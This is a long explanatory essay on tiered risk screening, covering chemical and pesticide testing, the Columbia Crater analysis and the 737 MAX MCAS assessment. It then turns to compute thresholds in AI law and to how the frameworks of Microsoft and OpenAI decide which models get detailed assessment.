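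The comparison also covers only chemicals with enough data for both methods. Beal and colleagues say the limited range of chemicals with cell and blood-concentration data hinders wider use, and they explore computer predictions to fill the gaps. These predictions let assessors screen more chemicals, but they add another uncertain input, and the 89% success rate may not hold for chemicals screened this way.

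Unilever's *Framework for classifying chemicals for repeat dose toxicity using NAMs* describes a smaller, less successful trial, which tried to sort 12 chemicals into levels of concern using cell tests and computer models. At first the method tended to put them in lower categories than the published animal evidence supported. The researchers then tried stricter criteria, which included dividing by five the boundaries for how much of a chemical the body absorbs. They report that the concept is workable but depends heavily on an adequate range of cell tests, and that defining "adequate" remains a major question. If they choose the new criteria to fit these 12 chemicals, they will need to test the criteria on others.

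### Calibrating pesticide limits with ponds

Pesticide regulators also calibrate simple tests against more realistic ones. In the European Union, the first tier for pesticides in water uses laboratory tests on a few standard species, such as a fish and a water flea. Assessors divide the result for the most sensitive species by a fixed factor, normally 100 for short-term toxicity to animals. In a higher tier, ecologists add the pesticide to outdoor ponds containing communities of insects, crustaceans and algae, and look for the highest concentration that does no appreciable harm. EFSA's guidance on small water bodies uses these pond experiments as a reference for calibrating the lower tiers.

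The factor that a pesticide needs is

required factor = laboratory result ÷ safe concentration in the pond

Suppose a pesticide harms water fleas in the laboratory at 10 micrograms per litre. Dividing by a safety factor of 100 gives a first-tier limit of 0.1. If the safe concentration in a pond is 0.3, a factor of about 33 would have been enough, so the limit is protective. If it is 0.05, a factor of 200 was needed, and the limit is twice as high as it should be. By repeating this comparison for enough pesticides, regulators can work out what share of them a factor of 100 covers and whether some types need a larger one.

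The test ponds stand in for real streams and ditches. If a vulnerable species is missing from the ponds, the safe concentration estimated from them will be too high, and a first-tier limit that regulators calibrate against that estimate may be too high as well.

### Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In its report later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how engineers had assessed the strike while the shuttle was in orbit.

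They used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply a piece of debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the component of the debris's velocity perpendicular to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers devised the original equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids and later adapted it to tiles, mainly to assess ice falling from the fuel tank at launch.

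In tests with small projectiles, Crater predicted deeper holes than the engineers observed, so they regarded it as conservative. The Board accepts that Crater was conservative within the tested range. Nobody knew how accurate it was outside that range. The Columbia foam was within the range in some respects but far outside it in others.

| Property of the debris | Range of the tests or the equation | Columbia analysis |
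|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4–2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1–3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The largest test cylinders were three-eighths of an inch across and 3 inches long, while the analysts modeled the Columbia foam as a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long. At the same density and speed and against the same tile, Crater predicts a hole about 11 times as deep for the larger cylinder.

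For Columbia, the Crater model predicted a hole deeper than the tile, through which hot gas could have reached the aluminium airframe during re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in the calibration tests and did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They judged that the foam had not gone all the way through the tile.

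Both reasons suggest that the true damage was less than Crater predicted, but neither shows that it was small enough for the tile to hold. Suppose a tile is 2 inches thick and Crater predicts a 4-inch hole. To conclude that the tile would hold, an engineer has to know that Crater overestimates the depth at least twofold for this particular impact. Tests with pieces of no more than 3 cubic inches could not establish that for a piece 400 times larger. Even for a piece within the tested range, a failed screen would not have shown whether the tile would hold.

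The engineers reached a similar conclusion about the wing's leading edge, which was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. A separate formula, calibrated with ice in 1984, indicated that debris striking a panel at more than 15 degrees would penetrate it. In one of the paths analysts calculated, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it wouldn't penetrate at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

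This second result was more important. Spaceflight Now reproduces the Board's conclusion that the foam breached the heat protection on the leading edge. Crater's warning was about the tiles, and it didn't cover the leading edge, where the fatal damage occurred. The warning still mattered because the sensible response was to look at the wing, and a clear picture might also have revealed the leading-edge damage.

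The engineers did ask for images of Columbia in orbit. The Board counted three requests, and at least eight missed opportunities that might have revealed the damage. One request reached the US military, but NASA cancelled it within 90 minutes. Managers had asked whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images, and the engineers learned that they had to show a mandatory need. They couldn't, because they needed the images to find out how serious the damage was.

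This requirement reversed the usual burden of proof in a tiered assessment, because the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the evidence they needed to assess the risk.

They also had no second tier of analysis ready to use. More detailed computer codes could handle larger projectiles, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them for this purpose because checking them against test data would take time. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this foam. He didn't consult the more experienced Boeing team in California that had previously done or overseen this work.

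On 24 January, the engineers presented their findings to the manager of the mission's support room. They stressed that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris in Boeing's database and that they didn't know where it had struck, but they concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight. An hour later, the manager told the mission's leaders that significant tile damage was possible but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but not that Crater was far outside its tested range. The leaders treated the damage as something to repair after landing.

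Past flights had encouraged this view. At a review in October 2002, NASA's fuel-tank managers argued that foam loss had never threatened flight safety. More than 110 shuttle flights had avoided fatal foam damage, which does limit the risk per flight to a few per cent. But the Board found only six earlier flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank. By the zero-miss formula, six harmless events are consistent with a risk of disaster of up to 39% per event, even if all six were similar to the Columbia strike. At least one was different, because the most recent piece had hit a booster rocket and not the shuttle itself.

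The Board later found that NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate, according to Spaceflight Now's list of the Board's findings. That finding was fair, but Crater had predicted serious damage, and its prediction was a reason to investigate further.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, examines the first crash and how Boeing had assessed the flight-control function involved.

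The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps up. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily.

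Aircraft makers start a safety assessment by asking what would happen if each function failed, and they rate the result by severity. The ratings that KNKT describes are roughly as follows:

| Rating | Effect of the failure |
|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work for the crew |
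| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or so much work or distress that the crew can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely |

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as Major. AirInsight quotes a finding that this rating did not require two more rigorous methods, which were compulsory only for failures rated Hazardous or Catastrophic. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers identify how each component can fail and trace the consequences. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from a dangerous outcome and work back to the failures that could cause it. The severity rating thus served as a screen that determined whether MCAS would get this more rigorous analysis, although it did not end the safety assessment.

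The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, and act immediately to relieve the force on the control column. It also assumed that they would follow a memorised procedure if the stabiliser kept moving. KNKT reports that Boeing made these assumptions for all its models and considered them consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

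An assumption about the crew affects more than one input to this assessment. A failure is Hazardous if the crew can't be relied on to do their tasks, so an assessor who assumes they will respond correctly has already mostly ruled out that rating.

Boeing tested how pilots would respond to MCAS in a flight simulator in 2012. Test staff made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots could recover using the control column alone. But the tests did not reproduce the sensor failure that might set off MCAS. In a real aircraft, that failure could also trigger warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots in the simulator therefore had a simpler problem to diagnose than a real crew would.

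In 2016, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation at low speeds from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The company reassessed the hazard, as a good screening procedure requires after a design change. Pilots tried the larger movement in the simulator and rated it Minor. The high-speed maximum barely changed, at 0.65 degrees, so Boeing kept the Major rating from the earlier high-speed tests. The new assessment used the same assumptions about pilots and again left out the accompanying warnings.

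On the Lion Air flight, the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees. The captain's stick shaker started just after take-off, and several warnings appeared. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain kept control for a time by using electric switches to move the stabiliser back. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the switches too little and ended up pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. The FAA's limit in certification tests is 75 pounds for a short pull with both hands.

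Neither the manuals nor the crew's training had mentioned MCAS. The pilots were also trying to complete a checklist for unreliable airspeed and follow instructions from air traffic control. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, found that pilots in the two crashes had not responded as Boeing assumed in its assessments. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT's conclusion that the assumptions were incorrect and inconsistent with a Major rating.

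The assumptions weren't absurd. A different crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta on its previous flight, with the same false reading and repeated nose-down movements, and had landed safely. KNKT suggests that a discussion with an engineer about the aircraft's earlier problems may have helped them identify the fault. But for a safety assessment it isn't enough that some crews can recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor fails in a way that sets off MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, so

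share of crews who fail to recover ≤ 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴

At least 9,999 crews in 10,000 would have to recover. A few successful simulator sessions can't support that figure, even if they are realistic.

A bounding analysis would have assumed that no crew recovers. That assumption makes unintended MCAS activation Catastrophic, so engineers would have had to do the detailed analyses. With a fault tree, they would probably have noticed that a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. But pilots have some part in handling almost every flight-control failure. If assessors never gave them credit, they would rate a great many failures as Catastrophic, and the ratings would no longer separate serious cases from minor ones. A more workable rule would credit a response only after ordinary pilots had shown it in a simulator with all the warnings that the real failure would produce.

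The deeper analysis might not have prevented the crashes. If the engineers had made the same assumption about pilots in the fault tree, it might have understated the risk too. The rating was also not the only problem. Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and the investigators also criticised maintenance and the crew's coordination.

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They covered designers' assumptions about how pilots respond, the effects of simultaneous alerts, and tools to help pilots see which failure to deal with first.

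### Why the two failures need different remedies

Crater predicted damage to Columbia, and people decided not to act on the warning. This counts here as a failure of escalation, because both the predicted damage and the size of the foam were triggers for further analysis. The MCAS assessment produced no comparable warning because its assumptions excluded the outcome that would have triggered one, so it counts as a missed hazard.

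Making Crater more pessimistic would not have helped. It already predicted a hole through the tile, and a larger overestimate in the calibration tests would have given the engineers more reason to discount the result. People who expect a screen to overestimate may stop believing it, a drawback of excess pessimism that the usual count of needless escalations leaves out. A better safeguard would have been a rule that automatically entitled the engineers to more evidence whenever a case failed the screen or fell outside its tested range. Anyone who wanted to overrule the result would have needed tests of comparable impacts, and the managers responsible for the schedule would not have decided whether the engineers could have their pictures.

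Such a rule would not have helped with MCAS, because Boeing's assessment gave it a rating that didn't require detailed analysis. Boeing's assessors needed to list the assumptions behind that rating and change them one at a time. If a slower or mistaken crew response would move a failure from Major to Catastrophic, the rating depends on that response, and assessors should treat the function as needing detailed analysis until someone has tested the response under realistic conditions. An independent reviewer could make this check without redoing the whole assessment, but would need to know what the simulator tests had left out.

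## Can training compute serve as the first screen for AI models?

Boeing gave MCAS a severity rating before engineers had studied it in detail, and that rating determined how closely they would study it. Laws on advanced AI also sort models early, using a single number called *training compute*, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model is in the riskiest class if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

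### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. Most language models need about six operations for each *parameter*, an adjustable number inside the model, and each *token*, a word or part of a word in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, about two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations.

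The developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but average 40% of that speed, will reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The two estimates should roughly agree, so an inspector with access to the records could check one against the other.

Both calculations are possible before training starts. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, under the Act's recitals developers are expected to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the European Commission's view that compute is "straightforward for providers to estimate". A capability test requires an existing model, and thorough testing takes weeks.

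The compute estimate is only as accurate as the developer's report. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter to EU leaders in which three policy organisations argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

### The EU's presumption and how to rebut it

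The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, keeps the original presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities.

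A company that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's guidelines with an earlier draft, points out that this may happen before training ends. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. The EU delayed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these rules stayed on schedule.

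Crossing the threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous, and the company can contest the presumption in its notification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives benchmark results and scaling laws as examples of evidence. A *scaling law* is a fitted relationship between a model's performance and quantities such as its size or training compute.

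The burden of proof is on the company. If the Commission accepts the company's argument, the extra duties end when the company learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A company therefore can't put off the work by filing a weak objection. But if the Commission is slow to decide, a company with a harmless model has to do the work in the meantime.

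The burden moves to the regulator when a model's training compute is below 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* shows that the Commission must consider the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data, among other things. The law doesn't treat low compute as proof of safety, but in practice someone outside the company has to notice the model and gather the evidence, usually with less information than the company has. Columbia's engineers were in a similar position when they had to show a need for images before they could get them.

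### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes the original training, later fine-tuning and other major modifications. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments agreed with the governor, uses the same figure and takes effect in January 2027.

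| Law | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Above 10²³ operations, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Document the model, publish a summary of its training data and follow a copyright policy |
| EU | Above 10²⁵ operations | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| California | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
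| California | Above 10²⁶ operations, from a developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk |
| New York | Above 10²⁶ operations, from a developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU's lower figure, 10²³, is only a guide to which models count as general-purpose, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions.

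In California, compute is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer can't avoid the duties by showing that its model is weak. Needless escalation is less of a burden there, because the duties consist largely of publishing and reporting. The revenue condition exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it can also miss hazards, since a model's ability to cause harm doesn't depend on its developer's income. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update these definitions.

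### Lighter assessment for similar models

Companies with models above the EU threshold can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's section on dangerous models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*.

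A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. The model has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. Alternatively, it was already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
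3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference, separately for each kind of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The new model qualifies if:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard negligible differences, and small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
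3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the reference model. A new model that qualifies doesn't need tests by independent outside evaluators, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

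The logic resembles NASA's inequality for satellites. If the reference model's risk is acceptable and the new model's is no higher, the new model's risk is acceptable too. But the company compares test scores, so the argument works only if lower scores mean lower risk. Two models that both score 98% on an easy test may differ greatly on harder tasks. The Code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which should reduce this problem.

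The company must show that its model qualifies, but it also makes the judgement itself, and two of the conditions for the new model depend on what the company knows or foresees. A company that hasn't looked hard for new dangers may find those conditions easy to meet. The first condition for reference models also has a gap, because a model already on the market in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it has never had a full assessment under the Code, as long as the company has no reason to think it unsafe.

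The Code limits gradual drift, in which each model becomes the reference for the next and small increases add up to a large one. A newer model must complete the full assessment before it can serve as a reference, which appears to exclude any model that took the lighter route. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment work it skipped.

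### Does less compute mean less danger?

Training compute measures how many operations it takes to train a model, not how risky the model is. A compute threshold can still catch every dangerous model if they all take more operations to train than the threshold, even if compute doesn't rank models perfectly by risk.

Developers have generally made language models more capable by using more compute. But in September 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on *post-training*, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and its use of a smaller model.

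Epoch had to estimate both figures because OpenAI publishes neither. The reversal shows how a law could miss a dangerous model, but not that any law has, since both models could be on the same side of a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and a more capable successor took 6 × 10²⁵. California's threshold would cover only the older model.

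GPT-5 is part of a wider trend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power when they produce an answer. Using more compute for initial training still helps, so training compute still partly indicates a model's ability.

Computation at the time of use is especially hard for these laws to handle, because a model that reasons for longer may solve problems it would otherwise fail, while its training compute stays the same. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Reasoning for a million tokens takes a thousand times as many, which is still only a fifty-millionth of 10²⁵.

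*Distillation* can also produce a capable model with little compute. A developer has a large model generate answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. This gives the smaller model some of the larger one's ability without the developer having to repeat the original training. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), smaller variants still count as general-purpose models in the EU if the larger models behind them do. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million. Rules like these depend on knowing where a model came from, which is hard to establish if a company has trained it on answers from a competitor's model.

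Fine-tuning by other companies leaves a further gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could use up to 10²⁵, as much as the EU threshold, without taking on those duties. The Commission set this limit high so that most companies could adapt models freely. But if post-training is an efficient way to add ability, a modification that uses far less than a third of the original compute could matter. Microsoft uses fine-tuning compute, along with legal scope, to decide when its screening starts.

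### A fixed threshold gets worse in both directions

As researchers find more efficient training methods, a given ability takes less compute. Suppose that a dangerous ability now takes at least 10²⁶ operations and that efficiency triples every year. After t years the minimum is

10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

which falls to 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. Until then, the EU threshold catches every model with that ability. Afterwards it can miss some.

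Meanwhile, chips are getting cheaper and more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold also covers more ordinary models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5–15 companies would face the strictest duties. In a statement published with the text by the Future of Life Institute, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

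The extra work could be considerable. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and every company must consider four specified kinds of risk. If 200 models each needed one 20-day evaluation per risk, the work would take a single team 16,000 working days, or about 64 years.

Raising the threshold would remove many of these evaluations, but it would also miss more models that were trained efficiently. Which matters more depends on what regulators want the screen to find. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so as those models improve, an ability that once put a model in the strictest class may no longer do so, and the threshold should rise. If regulators instead want to find every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, however far ahead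 the best models are. Nuclear engineers have a similar disagreement about whether a screening limit should be fixed or depend on the plant's total risk.

### Compute as one trigger among several

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made an early case for using compute only as an initial filter. The paper argued that compute can identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it is related to capability and regulators can measure it before a model is released. It also argued that regulators should not use compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

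Using a compute threshold to decide which models get a closer look is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because the closer look can clear them. It works less well for missed hazards, since a model below the threshold gets no closer look unless something else triggers one. The case for compute as a filter is therefore strongest when regulators investigate models with high compute without assuming that those with low compute are safe.

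Other triggers could catch some of the dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. Suppose that compute and a benchmark test each miss 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent and either result is enough to trigger a detailed assessment, both miss only 4%. If they miss the same models, the figure stays at 20%. Benchmarks seem a useful complement because a distilled model may take little compute to train but still score well. They can also understate what a model can do, so low compute and a low benchmark score together would not be conclusive.

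To work this way, the benchmark test has to cover models below 10²⁵ operations. The Code already has companies run light tests at trigger points they define by training compute, compute at the time of use, the number of users or the tools a model can access. If the results are worrying, the company must widen or deepen its assessment. But the Code's safety chapter applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class. Regulators could require a light test for models below the 10²⁵ threshold but above some lower figure, perhaps 10²³, which the EU already uses as a guide to what counts as a general-purpose model.

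The AI Act allows for such additions. Recital 111 describes the compute figure as an initial threshold that regulators should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter also asked for an updated threshold, capability-based criteria and a faster way for companies to contest the presumption.

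Progress has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, despite requests from experts and EU governments, and had given lower priority to rules on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Those criteria matter most for models below the threshold, where designation is the main way to catch a hazard that the threshold missed.

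## How do AI developers decide which models get a detailed assessment?

Lawmakers use training compute to pick out models for closer study, but developers largely decide how to study them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of 12 companies. Most of these companies set capability thresholds and compare their models' test results with them. A thorough assessment takes weeks, so some companies first run quicker tests to see which models need one. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe such a procedure, and Anthropic had one in its 2025 policy.

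### Microsoft's screen

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, has the clearest division into two tiers. The first is a *leading indicator assessment*, a set of benchmark tests of general ability. The second, which takes more resources, is a *deeper capability assessment* that tests for five dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, expert-level work without supervision, loss of human control over the model, and large-scale manipulation of people.

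Microsoft screens every model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, so for most models, screening depends on training compute. Microsoft also screens a model it has fine-tuned, whether its own or another company's, if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the original model's compute.

When another company keeps its compute figures secret, as often happens, Microsoft assumes that the original model took 10²⁵ operations and screens the fine-tuned model if fine-tuning took more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This default is conservative if the original took more than 10²⁵ operations, because the true limit would be higher, but too lenient if it took less. Microsoft applies the default to other companies' frontier models, which probably took more than 10²⁵ operations, so it will usually be conservative.

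The benchmarks cover six abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

A benchmark has to meet three requirements. It must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%, so that their scores can still differ. It must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, and not an application, such as predicting financial markets. It also needs enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers. A model that gets 60% of questions right in the long run will usually score within 10 percentage points of that on a test of 100 questions, and within 3 points on one of 1,000.

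The 70% figure is a rule for choosing benchmarks, and scoring above it doesn't by itself move a model to the deeper tier. Because of the rule, Microsoft has to replace its benchmarks as models improve, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

Microsoft runs the tests during and after pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of data), after post-training and before release. It repeats them at least every six months, because new tools and further fine-tuning can make an existing model more capable.

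Microsoft gives a model the deeper assessment if it is "demonstrating frontier capabilities". It doesn't publish what score a model needs to count as frontier, or how close it must be to the best models. If "frontier" means close to the best current models, the threshold rises as those models improve, as it does for the AI Act's high-impact capabilities.

Microsoft could defend a rising bar by arguing that an attacker gains little from a model if equally capable ones are freely available. Its deeper assessment does consider existing tools, including models that anyone can download. But the best models at the time may be available only through services with safeguards and monitoring, in which case a weaker, less protected model could still be harmful.

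### What Microsoft's deeper assessment adds

In the deeper assessment, evaluators test directly for the dangerous capabilities and put much more work into elicitation. They may fine-tune the model for the task, improve the prompts, connect it to useful tools or have several copies work together. Microsoft wants them to allow for the resources attackers would have in each scenario. They must also record their assumptions and any doubts about their methods. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators.

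Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is rated medium if it helps an unskilled person with parts of a simple attack, such as choosing targets for phishing. It is rated high if it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with a highly disruptive attack. Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules, but a model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards.

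Microsoft hasn't yet defined these ratings for loss of control or harmful manipulation, and says it is still researching how to test for them. So for two of the five dangers, the screen can send a model to a second tier that has no threshold to compare it with.

### How a general test can miss a specialised danger

Developers can safely clear a model because of weak general ability only if every dangerous model has strong general ability. That assumption is plausible for models trained on a broad range of text, particularly in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs many of the skills of a good software engineer. It is less plausible for models trained narrowly on one dangerous field. A model trained mostly on biological data might give useful advice on altering a virus and still do badly at mathematics, long documents and planning.

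Such a model might not even qualify for Microsoft's screen. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of text about viruses. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10²¹ operations. If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the fine-tuning would have to be more than 500 times larger to require a leading indicator assessment.

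Once a model has had a deeper assessment, Microsoft can require another after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability. This safeguard is partial because it covers specialised versions of the strongest models, but not of models that never reached the deeper tier.

Microsoft could treat models with heavy training in a dangerous field as toxicologists treat organophosphates, and send them straight to tests in that field. Few models would qualify, so the extra work should be small.

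Microsoft says general benchmarks are currently the most useful leading indicator. As other evaluations mature, it intends to screen more directly for dangerous capabilities, including weapons development and cyberattacks.

Staff at one AI developer work out scenarios for each danger and look for *technical bottlenecks*, the difficult steps that stop most attackers. They use these bottlenecks in the leading indicator assessment to rule out some scenarios early.

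A bottleneck test has a useful mathematical property. Suppose that an attack requires several steps, and let pᵢ be the chance that an attacker with the model's help completes step i. Then

P(all steps) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

because nobody can complete the whole attack without completing its hardest step. This is true however the steps depend on each other. If attackers with the model's help manage one necessary step only 2% of the time, the whole attack succeeds at most 2% of the time, even if the model is excellent at everything else. A general benchmark gives no such limit. The argument does require that attackers have no way around the step, and that the test doesn't underestimate how much the model helps with it.

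### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI screens its models with tests for particular dangers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold in any of these, and during development as well for one that reaches the Critical threshold.

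The screening tier consists of *scalable evaluations*, which are automated tests on proxy tasks. OpenAI sets *indicative thresholds* for these tests in advance, levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The more resource-intensive tier consists of *deep dives*, which can include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

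Every model covered by the framework undergoes the scalable evaluations before release. The results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. If every result is below its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action.

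When a result exceeds an indicative threshold, the group can therefore accept the pessimistic result and add safeguards, much as NASA may redesign a satellite that fails in DAS, or it can ask for a better estimate. Engineers use both responses. Neither is automatic at OpenAI, which bases the decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and doesn't publish the values of its indicative thresholds.

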